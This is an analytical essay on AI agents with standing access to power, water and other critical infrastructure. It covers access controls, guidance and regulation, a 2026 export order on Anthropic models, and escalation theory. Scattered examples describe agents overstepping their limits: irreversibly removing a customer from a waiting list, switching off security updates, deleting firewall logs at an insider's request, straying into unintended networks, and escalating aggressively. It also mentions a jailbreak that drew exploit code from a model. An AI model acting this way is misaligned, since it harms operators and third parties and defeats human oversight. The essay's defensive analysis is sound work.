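# AI agents with standing access to critical infrastructure and the risk of escalation between states

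## What standing access is, and how it could be misread

Standing access to a computer system is permission to use it that stays valid between tasks until someone revokes it. Companies and public bodies have begun to give AI agents such permission, and some of those agents work in critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, telecoms, finance and health. States also use AI to enter such systems abroad. Computer security and the study of war both bear on whether these kinds of access could lead one government to mistake an accident, a routine deployment or espionage for an attack, and whether that mistake could grow into a conflict.

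A hypothetical case shows how hard it can be to tell why an AI agent has access to a system. During a diplomatic crisis between two states, an engineer at a grid company in one of them finds an unfamiliar account on the controller of a large substation. The account's name marks it as an AI agent. It has permission to change settings, including those that open and close the breakers, and the log shows that it has changed two settings. The power has stayed on. The company calls the ministry, and officials have a few hours before the cabinet meets to decide what the agent is. The log might look much the same under several explanations. The agent could be a maintenance tool that a contractor installed and forgot to mention, or a foreign vendor could be running it as its contract allows. The rival state could have put it there to monitor the flow of power or to cut it. Or someone could have given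 the agent an unrelated task, and it reached the controller while carrying that out.

### Agents, equipment and permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools and credentials to pursue a task over many steps, with little human input at each one. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a typical agent as a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) connected to tools, outside data, a memory and a way to plan. The model chooses an action and the tools carry it out. Some agents also create other agents to do parts of a task, and their operators do not always see this happen.

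Agents' persistence and unpredictability make the engineer's problem harder. Atir (2025), in *The Rise of Agentic AI*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that an agent can keep working without further instructions once someone has set the task, and can carry information from one session to the next. The agent on the substation controller may therefore be acting on an order that a contractor gave months ago. Older automatic systems followed a known set of rules, but according to an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, current agents may respond to the same input in different ways. Engineers often look for the cause of a fault by reproducing it, but with an agent this may reveal nothing.

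The substation controller is a piece of operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cyber security agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses a common model that divides such systems into layers. The sensors and switches that touch the physical process are at the bottom. Local controllers are above them, followed by the screens and software that staff use to supervise a process or a site, and the ordinary business network is at the top. Language models and agents typically belong in the top layer, where they work on data that has left the control network. An agent with an account on a controller is several layers below its usual place, so the engineer has some reason for alarm even before she knows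 whose agent it is.

How much reason a government has to worry depends on what the agent's account permits. Read access lets an agent see data, such as the temperature readings it uses to predict when a generator will need repair. Write access lets it change settings, schedules or the logic by which a breaker trips. CISA and its partners urge caution about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before the operators notice it. Read access can still worry a government, even though it cannot open a breaker, because network diagrams and equipment lists are valuable to anyone planning later damage, and an agent gathering them for a maintenance report collects the same files a spy would.

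The length of the permission matters as well as its reach. Suppose the grid company keeps a maintenance account on the controller. With standing access, the agent can log in on any day of the year, on Monday to update the software and again on Saturday without a recorded reason. With just-in-time access, the agent has no working key between jobs. When a fault appears, it requests permission, and a person or an automatic policy check allows it to alter that one controller for perhaps forty minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for privileged or high-impact actions, and advise organisations to replace long-lived keys with ones that expire when the job is complete. For data that an AI system only needs to read, CISA prefers that the control network push the data out, so that the AI system needs no lasting access to that network.

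Security specialists favour short-lived permissions chiefly because a thief can use a stolen key only for as long as it works. Just-in-time access also helps the officials in the ministry, because each entry is recorded with the agent's name, the fault it was sent to fix and the time it was allowed. A login outside the allowed time is suspicious, while a login within it has an innocent explanation that officials can check. With standing access, officials can tell that somebody once trusted the agent, but not what it was doing during a particular login.

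Some ambiguity remains even when permissions are short-lived. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches across a company. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both. An investigator would later find an authorised agent, a genuine maintenance job and a gap in the logs where the evidence should be, the same things they would find after careless housekeeping.

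### Three situations

There are three kinds of possible explanation for the agent in the substation, which differ in who runs the agent and who agreed to its presence.

The simplest case is the domestic agent, which an operator runs in its own systems at home, with no other state involved. Its actions can still look like foreign sabotage. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Someone who finds a control system with its updates disabled during a crisis may well assume that an intruder has been lowering the defences. Officials could rule this situation in or out quickly if they had a list of legitimate agents, and Atir has proposed that the US government keep a national registry of agents in critical sectors. However, a missing entry would prove little if operators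 were slow to register.

The licensed foreign agent works with the operator's permission, but a company abroad supplies or runs it. Some control equipment now comes with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. CISA and its partners remind operators that foreign companies are subject to their own countries' laws and may have to follow government directions that go against a customer's interests. The operator's permission therefore does not rule out the vendor acting against the operator. A vendor's remote session that would normally go unnoticed may look threatening during a crisis with the vendor's government, even if the agent does exactly what it did the week before. The vendor's government could also misread the operator's actions. If the operator cuts the vendor off as a precaution, that government may see the move as hostile.

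The last kind is the uninvited agent, which is inside another state's systems without permission. Someone may have sent it there deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China-linked groups used Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025. An agent sent by a state may establish a foothold, which is hidden, lasting access for spying or later disruption. Both purposes can require much the same access at the start. An agent may also enter an outside system without an order from its operator, which is an unintended intrusion. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that states could lose control of fully autonomous agents that plan and execute cyber operations. That argument is a forecast about a class of weapon and cannot establish how often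 agents stray.

Sent and strayed agents are considered together because the victim sees an intruder in either case and has to infer who is responsible and whether they meant it. This inference is called attribution, and agents may make both judgments harder. The Carnegie Endowment describes a security lapse among autonomous agents run by 17,000 human operators, each controlling nearly ninety agents on average, and argues that identity and authorship become much harder to trace at that scale. Even a victim that identified the operator would still have to work out whether the operator intended the intrusion, since the agent may have gone somewhere the operator didn't expect.

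The situations can also overlap. If the rival state's hackers take over the contractor's maintenance tool, the log will show a domestic agent with valid credentials, even though a foreign government is directing it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in general terms that whoever misuses a trusted agent acts under its identity, and that the resulting records appear legitimate.

### Misreading and escalation

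A misreading is a state's wrong judgement of the cause, author or purpose of an event. It can run in either direction.

A government may mistake an accident for an attack, or believe it has been attacked when nothing has happened. In August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, two American destroyers spent hours defending themselves against further attacks that never occurred. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation for the US Air Force, recounts that the United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities and that Congress passed a resolution authorising the use of force. The real attack two days earlier presumably made the imaginary ones easier to believe.

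A government may also mistake an attack for an accident. In the invented case, the ministry might decide that the agent is the contractor's forgotten tool, tell the company to tidy up its user accounts, and leave the rival state's access in place. This error draws less attention but can do as much harm, because the intruder can still cut the power and may conclude that the victim does not much mind. Officials who treat every unexplained login as hostile will miss few attacks but raise many false alarms, and waiting for proof has the opposite effect.

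A ministry may also misread only part of an intrusion. It may correctly identify who is responsible but read a spy's foothold as preparation for sabotage, or it may recognise an attack but blame the wrong state.

Older writing on war tended to assume that the worst of these errors was avoidable. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a 1965 memorandum, the American strategist Bernard Brodie thought it entirely reasonable to assume that one could usually tell an accidental outbreak of fighting from a deliberate attack, and this made him less worried about uncontrolled escalation. He had in mind a major offensive against Europe, which is hard to launch by accident or to confuse with anything else. Two altered settings on a substation controller are easier to make by accident and easier to misread. If states can't usually tell an accident from an attack in such cases, Brodie's reason for worrying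 less no longer applies.

Escalation has a fairly settled definition. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) follows the 2008 study in defining it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The participants need not agree on where the threshold lies. We need to distinguish three kinds of escalation.

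- Deliberate escalation is a step that a state takes knowing that it will, or may well, raise the level of conflict. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy.
- Inadvertent escalation is a conflict growing because one side did not foresee how the other would read a deliberate act. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed into North Korea, and China, which found the advance unacceptably threatening, entered the war.
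- Accidental escalation is a conflict growing because of an act or failure that nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night.

For agents, the distinction depends on what someone ordered. A state escalates inadvertently if it plants an agent in a foreign grid to gather intelligence and regards this as routine, but its neighbour regards it as the opening move of a war. If the agent was meant for a university network and reached the grid without orders, any escalation that follows begins with an accident. The victim's response, though, will usually be deliberate. RAND notes that deliberate escalation prompted by a false report of attack does not fit neatly into one category, and misreading tends to produce cases like this, in which an accident leads to a considered decision. Mazarr and colleagues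 add that when a rival inadvertently crosses a state's threshold, that state will more likely than not presume the rival meant to, especially in a war or an intense crisis. They base this judgement on escalation theory, not on a count of cases.

SIPRI describes a hypothetical case in which escalation begins without any official misreading anything at the outset. Two states deploy agents, one to attack networks and the other to defend them, and each agent learns that aggression achieves its goal faster, until the exchange has real-world consequences. States' usual restraint makes this less likely. According to Just Security, they typically calibrate their cyber operations to stay below the threshold of serious escalation, but it is uncertain whether agents would do the same.

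A confidence-building measure is an arrangement, such as a hotline or advance notice, that helps rivals judge each other's intentions correctly. In the invented case, it might be a phone number the ministry can call to ask its counterpart whether the agent is theirs, though the counterpart may lie or may not know. RAND warns that such measures may also encourage a rival to escalate deliberately, because they show that a state is anxious to avoid a fight.

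### The question in testable form

The argument that standing access endangers peace between states has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

*Ambiguity.* Access must produce ambiguous events, in which competent people with the available records cannot tell whether they are seeing an accident, a routine job, espionage or an attack. Write access alone does not meet this condition, and neither does misbehavior that the agent's operator can explain within hours.

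*Misjudgement.* States must misjudge some of these events. A misjudgement counts only if the people who decide what the state will do still believe it after whatever checking they have time for. An engineer's alarm in the first hour or a newspaper's guess is not enough.

The misjudgement must change what the state does. The state retaliates, expels a vendor or puts forces on alert when it would otherwise have done nothing, or it leaves in place an attacker it would otherwise have removed.

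Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that agents cause 200 ambiguous events a year, that governments misjudge one in twenty, and that one misjudgement in fifty changes what a government does. The expected number of consequential misreadings is then 200 × 1/20 × 1/50, or 0.2 a year, which is one every five years. Doubling the number of agents might double the number of events without changing the other two figures. A crisis might raise those two figures while the number of events stays flat, so an average taken over quiet years would understate the danger during a crisis. Equipment fails and governments misjudge each other even without AI, so what matters is how many misreadings the agents add to that baseline.

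History gives some reason to expect the last link to be weak. Provocative incidents can worsen crises, but the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) finds few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That finding doesn't cover the considerable harm a state can do short of war. Policymakers can also be mistaken when they authorise force, as they were with the American air strikes of August 1964.

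## What access AI agents have and how it is controlled

Agents can cause ambiguous events in a power grid or water network only if they have access to it, and how serious those events are depends on what the agents can change there. Surveys and official documents show that operators of critical infrastructure use a good deal of AI, but contain much less information about agents and seldom distinguish read access from write access.

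### Where operators use AI

In December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Load-Bearing*, the result of a year's research on AI in American infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The study finds the same pattern today, with more at stake. It also predicts that AI will gradually displace staff, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse a decision, so safeguards would cost more the longer operators waited. Because the study's examples of AI include supply chain analysis and the detection of software vulnerabilities, its conclusion is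 about reliance on AI in general and does not show how many agents have access to equipment.

In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives of 60 investor-owned utilities in more than 40 American states. According to the trade magazine T&D World, every company was "piloting or deploying" traditional AI, 68 per cent were doing so with generative AI, 42 per cent with physical AI (the kind that runs robots and other machines) and 38 per cent, or about 23 companies, with agentic AI. The agentic AI figure would count a company testing an agent on an isolated computer the same as one using an agent in its control room, and it does not show whether any of the agents can change a setting. The survey also left out municipal utilities and cooperatives.

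RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports that British officials also have limited visibility of where and how organisations deploy AI, and that there is no widely adopted method for monitoring how AI affects the resilience of essential services. It describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, which is now collecting evidence through interviews and surveys, mainly in energy and water. Any figure for the number of agents in British infrastructure is a guess until this project or a similar one produces a count.

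Accounts of specific uses of AI vary in quality. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* covers both systems that grid operators already run and the researchers' own simulations. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reports what officials told a conference about demonstration projects. HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, an article on a homeland security site, makes broad claims about agents in hospitals and banks. Few accounts give an AI system's actual permissions, so the table shows the minimum access each task would need.

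| Sector | Task | Role | Least access needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Inspecting equipment, detecting faults early, managing outages | Mostly advisory | Read | Executives' answers (T&D World) |
| Power | Isolating faults on transmission lines | Acting | Write | General statement about existing practice (RAND) |
| Power | Adjusting heating and cooling in large buildings to reduce demand | Acting | Write, in the building's controls | Early deployments and a simulation (RAND) |
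| Power | Modelling the possible states of a grid | Advisory | Read | Demonstration projects (MeriTalk) |
| Water and energy | Predicting maintenance needs and demand | Advisory | Read | General statement about British practice (RAND) |
| Health | Clinical decision support, patient routing, medication management | Unclear | Unclear | Broad claim about agents (HSToday) |
| Transport and telecoms | Keeping transport safe, protecting networks | Unclear | Unclear | General statement about AI (Pendleton and colleagues) |

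The AI that acts directly on equipment is usually simpler than a language model. According to CISA and its partners, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Each model can do only its one narrow job. Agents built on language models seem mostly to advise. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* reports that American operators have recently started using tools in which several agents support a decision. Evidence of a language-model agent with standing write access to a controller is harder to find, though operators have good security reasons not to disclose one. CISA expects equipment makers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can change how a process runs.

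AI can confuse people in a control room even when its access is authorised. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid, increasing the number of operators that had AI. Beyond a certain point, the whole grid's performance began to decline because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, which operators without it struggled to understand. The simulations can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice, but they show one way authorised AI can create ambiguity without any fault or intruder. If a grid crosses a border, the confused operator may be in another country.

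### A thirty-minute permission

Suppose a water company wants an agent to slow a pump whose bearings are overheating. The company and its figures are invented, but the controls follow guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners issued on 1 May 2026.

The company first gives the agent its own identity, with a cryptographic key that no person or other agent shares. It records this identity and the agent's role in a registry, and its systems refuse any agent or key not listed there. Staff periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. CISA and its partners add that an agent's identity should look different in the logs from an ordinary user's or machine's, so that an investigator can tell an agent's command from an engineer's.

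An identity establishes who the agent is, but it does not yet permit the agent to do anything. When the agent notices the overheating, it asks a permission server for a token, which is a short piece of data that other computers can check. The token contains four facts:

- the agent's identity;
- the name of the duty engineer on whose behalf it is acting;
- the permitted action, which is to set the speed of pump 3 to between 1,100 and 1,300 revolutions per minute;
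- the expiry time, 14:30, half an hour after issue.

The server signs the token cryptographically, so if the agent changed the speed range or the time, the signature would no longer match and the pump's controls would reject the command. The agent cannot raise its own privileges, and it can pass a permission to another agent only with approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

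The controls check the token each time the agent sends a command, even to a single pump. Some systems check permissions only once, when the agent starts up, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an intruder can exploit an old "allow" decision long after the reason for it no longer applies.

The company may let an automatic policy approve actions that are easy to undo, such as slowing a pump, but a person has to approve an action like draining a reservoir before the agent takes it. The people who design or operate the system must decide in advance which actions need approval, because an agent that decided for itself could get it wrong in the cases that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a minor real case in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get the user what they wanted, and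 could not put the customer back. Asking the user for approval first would have taken a few seconds.

The agent works in a part of the network from which it cannot write to the logs, and a person reviews any request to delete records. These controls would have stopped the patching agent from deleting firewall logs for a malicious insider. Protected logs may also help to convince another government, but they are less useful if nobody can read them. Agents produce long chains of reasoning, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that the resulting records are often so large and repetitive that investigators struggle to find the relevant part.

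At 14:30 the token expires by itself. If the company wants to stop the agent sooner, it removes the agent's identity from the registry and the next check fails. The company can also set the system to reduce an agent's permissions as soon as the agent does something unexpected.

Suppose a thief copies the token at 14:10. The thief has twenty minutes to adjust one pump within a range of 200 revolutions per minute, all of it safe. The copy is useless if the controls also require fresh proof that the sender holds the agent's private key. Now suppose the thief instead steals a standing password to an account covering 40 pumps with 25 settings each, and the company discovers the theft after 90 days. The thief has access to 1,000 settings for 2,160 hours, or 2,160,000 setting-hours. That is about 6.5 million times the access given by the token, which covers one setting for a third of an hour.

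That ratio overstates the difference in harm, because a thief who wants to break something rarely needs 90 days. The limit on pump speed may protect the pump better than the time limit, because a thief whose token allowed any speed could wreck the pump well within twenty minutes. The time limit is more useful to investigators, who would have to check three months of logins after a password theft.

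Tokens do little against an intruder who takes over the agent, because a hijacked agent can request a new one. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The company had checked the agent's permissions only when it installed the agent. Narrow roles and human approval limit what such an intruder can obtain.

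### Old equipment and continuous operation

An office can adopt most of these controls with current software, but a waterworks often cannot. CISA and its partners note that many sites rely on older equipment that lacks standard data formats and computing power. A controller from the 1990s may only be able to check a password. The usual workaround is to put a newer computer, called a gateway, in front of it. The gateway checks the agent's token and then logs in to the controller with the old password. This keeps the password from the agent, but anyone who breaks into the gateway gets it.

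In many control rooms, successive shifts share one login, partly so that nobody gets locked out in an emergency. If the company connects an agent through that login, the log records the agent's commands under the same name as the operators' commands. It shows that a setting changed and when, but not whether a person or an agent changed it.

Checking every command centrally also adds a delay, which hardly matters for a pump but is a serious problem for a protective breaker that has to open within a fraction of a second. CISA warns in its guidance that AI systems may themselves be too slow for such work, so an agent would seldom be the right tool for it.

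Replacing the equipment would solve most of this, but operators have to keep the water running while they do it. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within fifteen minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover from it. Almost no operator has the budget or staff to upgrade everything at once, and operators must check that each patch is compatible with how the plant works before they install it. Simonovich expects a surge of software that its makers no longer support, and recommends divided networks and minimal permissions to contain the damage. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells equipment and security to these operators, but CISA's remarks on old equipment are consistent with it.

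Revocation is the hardest control to apply, because cutting off an agent that is balancing pressure across a water network may leave some valves half open with nothing adjusting them. The same can happen if an agent's access expires before it finishes a job. CISA and its partners therefore want operators to build in a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to include steps for bypassing the AI in their emergency plans. In the example, the token's expiry should block new commands while the pump holds its last safe speed. An agent with a larger job has to hand over to a conventional controller, and staff should confirm the handover before they revoke the agent's key.

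Manual control also requires staff who remember how to do it, and CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes that skill. So a company that suspects someone has hijacked its agent may have to choose between leaving a possible intruder in control of the equipment and interrupting operations itself. Outsiders could mistake that interruption for an attack.

### What the rules require

The guidance of 1 May 2026 comes from cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Besides the controls in the pump example, it advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also says they should start small, extend an agent's access as they learn how it behaves, and prioritise being able to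 reverse its actions over efficiency.

The same document opens with the observation that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities. This suggests that the agencies were writing for companies that had already begun using agents. It does not prove that operators are ignoring the advice, because an agent can do low-risk work in a critical organisation.

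The guidance on operational technology that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 is stricter about control. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person takes part in the decision, and they say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also want buyers to negotiate with equipment makers for the right to switch off AI features, details of where the models run, and notice if the maker finds signs that its AI can take inappropriate action. They acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing and that few exist for operational technology.

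Neither document is binding, although both may gain some force over time. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), tells clients to expect more pressure to comply and to keep records of what they have done to reduce the risks. A company that loses control of an agent may well have to explain to a court or an insurer why it did not follow the public advice.

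The European Union has binding rules on AI, but those for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. Its AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property, so an agent that only schedules maintenance may fall outside the definition. The maker of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks throughout its life, build in automatic logging, and design it so that a person can oversee and stop it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. Even then, the Act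 requires infrastructure systems to be registered nationally rather than in the public European database, so it will not produce a public count of them.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, draw on the Act and international safety standards to outline four modes of oversight, which they match to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. They want limits on autonomy because AI systems can handle uncertainty that statistics can describe but struggle with cascading failures and crises, which go beyond their training. If that is right, an agent's good record in quiet years is weak evidence of how it will behave when several things fail at once.

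One objection to voluntary guidance is that it arrives after agents are in use. When Deloitte surveyed the American utilities in April 2026, more than a third were already testing or using agents. The Five Eyes published their guidance on agents the following month, and the European duties will begin about twenty months after the survey. This timing fits the wider pattern that Pendleton and colleagues describe.

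Operators have responded mostly by organising themselves. According to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*, nearly 50 companies in six sectors, including several of the largest American electric utilities, have joined an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to manage risks that no single company or industry can handle alone. They point to their operational expertise, which regulators often lack. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports a flexible approach from outside the industry, on the grounds that rigid checklists go out of date almost as soon as officials write them.

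This argument is fair against rules that prescribe particular products or techniques. It is much weaker against a rule that every agent must have its own identity and an expiring key, because security specialists gave the same advice about human users and ordinary software long before agents existed. The alliance mainly aims to share knowledge of vulnerabilities and prepare for emerging risks. This could be useful, but a company can pursue all of these aims and still leave an agent with a permanent password.

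### Agents from abroad

An operator that follows all this advice may still not control whether an agent it buys from a foreign company keeps running. On 12 June 2026, the American company Anthropic received a US export control order covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

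The letter gave no details of the security concern. The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026) reports that the letter came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, after the government learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Several officials had already worried that people could use Mythos to exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities.

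Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to tell officials when it finds serious jailbreaks.

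The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Everyone knew within hours who had given the order and what it did, but observers disagreed about its purpose. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated it as a step towards making it normal for states to cut off access to foreign services, and called it the "kill switch" made real. *The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects that reading and argues that the government was trying to deal with a safety problem and used the only legal tool immediately available, which happened to apply to foreigners. This account better fits the fact that Americans lost access too.

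The practical harm to infrastructure was probably small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* judges that leading American models are not yet deeply integrated into Europe's critical infrastructure or public administration, and calls this a narrow window of insulation. Suppliers are working to integrate them further. Anthropic has announced partnerships with two large technology contractors, DXC, which is to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, and Tata Consultancy Services, which is to build products on Claude for healthcare and the public sector. The announcements do not show that an agent is running any of these systems, but through such contractors an airline or a hospital could come to depend on an American model without signing a contract with an American AI company.

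*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, besides the order against Anthropic, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A foreign utility therefore has to plan in case its supplier's government revokes its agent's access, perhaps outside working hours and without giving a reason. The order did not show that a government can take control of an agent abroad and make it open a breaker. That would require the supplier's cooperation or a successful intrusion, and would be a far more hostile act than revoking access.

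To the engineers on duty, a legal cut-off may at first look like any other failure. The agent stops responding, and until someone finds the supplier's announcement, the cause could be a broken connection, an attack or a foreign government's order. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether a supplier's AI can run on the operator's own premises without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. An operator that gets this in its contract can keep the agent running for some time after a foreign government has ordered the supplier to stop. An operator without it will need the same fallback to conventional control that it needs when it revokes an agent itself, but may not be able to choose when to use it.

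## What theory predicts

A government that finds a rival's software in its power grid has little reason to believe the rival's explanation. Scholars of war have long argued that two states in this position can end up fighting even when neither wants to. Most of them were writing about armies or human hackers, and the newest work concerns AI agents that might replace the hackers. Hardly any of this research deals with an agent that a water company bought to manage its pumps, so each argument needs testing before anyone applies it to standing access in general.

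### Spying that looks like preparation

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and their response then alarms the first. Lawfare traces the idea to Thucydides, who thought Sparta's fear of a growing Athens had made war between them inevitable. Ben Buchanan applies it to computer networks in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He argues that a state that wants to be able to attack a network in a future war has to break into it well in advance. A state that only wants to defend itself also has reason to break in, because it can then see what a rival's hackers are preparing. The state that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether it is meant for attack or defense, and feels threatened either way. Two states that mean each other no harm may therefore break into each other's networks and alarm each other.

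*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) shows that attackers have to start so early because they must do much of the work on a serious cyber attack inside the target's network, whereas a state can build a bomber on its own territory. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 had studied the grid companies' systems at length. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, followed months or years of spying and would have been useless against North Korean ones. Some attacks, such as flooding a bank's website with traffic, need no preparation, but they do little harm.

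The Ukrainian case also suggests that an intruder's purpose can change, since there is some evidence that the hackers entered to spy and decided to attack later. A state that says it is only spying may be telling the truth today and still use the same access to cut the power next month, so its rival has no reason to rely on the assurance. The state would also rather not give that assurance, because admitting to an intrusion helps the victim end it.

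Defenders have some clues to an intruder's intent. Industrial control systems usually hold less worth stealing than a ministry's email, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack. Small test attacks also suggest preparation, as does a burst of messages between the hidden program and whoever controls it. Buchanan and Cunningham regard none of these clues as conclusive, because ordinary spying can produce the same messages and a real attack may come without them.

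The dilemma is most dangerous if attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits then risks losing more. Many writers assume this is true of computer networks, but Rebecca Slayton disputes it in ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*, a discussion of Buchanan's book among scholars. If she is right, a state that finds an intruder can more often safely remove it and wait.

A frightened state may do nothing, so a theory of escalation must also explain why fear would lead to force. The usual model comes from the political scientist Barry Posen, who described a conventional war in which one side's ordinary operations unintentionally threaten the other's nuclear forces. The threatened state mistakes this for a deliberate attempt to disarm it and may resort to nuclear weapons. Buchanan and Cunningham apply this model to espionage. In their scenario, one state breaks into another's networks in peacetime,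 and years later the two enter a crisis, perhaps after their military aircraft collide. The second state then searches its networks more thoroughly and finds an intruder that may have been there since before the crisis. A crisis therefore makes a state more likely to discover intrusions at the same time as it makes leaders more likely to assume the worst about them.

Those leaders might use force because they expect the intruder to cripple their military if they wait. The crisis has already persuaded them that the rival is hostile, which makes an innocent explanation harder to accept. Surprised people may also be more inclined to see an act as deliberate, and angry people take more risks, although frightened people take fewer. The specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may not be present when ministers decide.

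American officials made part of this mistake in February 1998, when they discovered intruders in military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq. They assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers (Acton 2020, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*). Parts of the government had begun to prepare a response before investigators identified them. The officials had time to correct their error, which they might not have had in the middle of a war.

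Buchanan and Cunningham looked for signs that the United States and China understand the danger. American policy recognised that a rival could mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Chinese writings discussed how hard it is to tell the two apart, but did not mention that confusing them might lead to escalation. Chinese officials may have overlooked this risk or may think it negligible. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that nobody can dismiss the risk, and they admit that a reader could take the same evidence to show no added risk.

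### Entanglement with nuclear forces

Acton examines the systems through which a state commands its nuclear forces, including early-warning satellites and the links that carry orders. These systems often serve conventional forces too, an overlap scholars call entanglement. An intruder interested only in conventional forces can therefore end up in equipment the victim would need in a nuclear war.

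A government could then mistake spying for an attack, or think that malware which had spread by accident was aimed at its nuclear forces. It might also blame the rival it is confronting for something a third country did. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a worse hypothetical case, in which an outsider attacks both rivals at once and each blames the other. A leader who fears losing the country's nuclear weapons may feel pressure to use them first or, more plausibly, to issue threats and disperse missiles in ways that make later use more likely.

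Even a state that did not fear losing its whole arsenal could react badly. If the United States wrongly believed that Russia was attacking US early-warning systems, it might infer that Russia was about to launch nuclear weapons. When Acton wrote, US policy explicitly left open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on such systems.

False alarms about cyber attacks are also harder to end than false alarms about missiles. If a radar wrongly reports incoming missiles, the error becomes clear when nothing lands. A well-made cyber attack on a command system may show no signs until someone tries to give an order, so a government that suspects one can't rule it out just because nothing has happened. Acton points out that a state could reasonably suspect an attack without any evidence, merely because it thinks its rival is skilled. It may also blame hackers for an ordinary breakdown,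 and the staff who would otherwise be blamed have a motive to encourage the idea.

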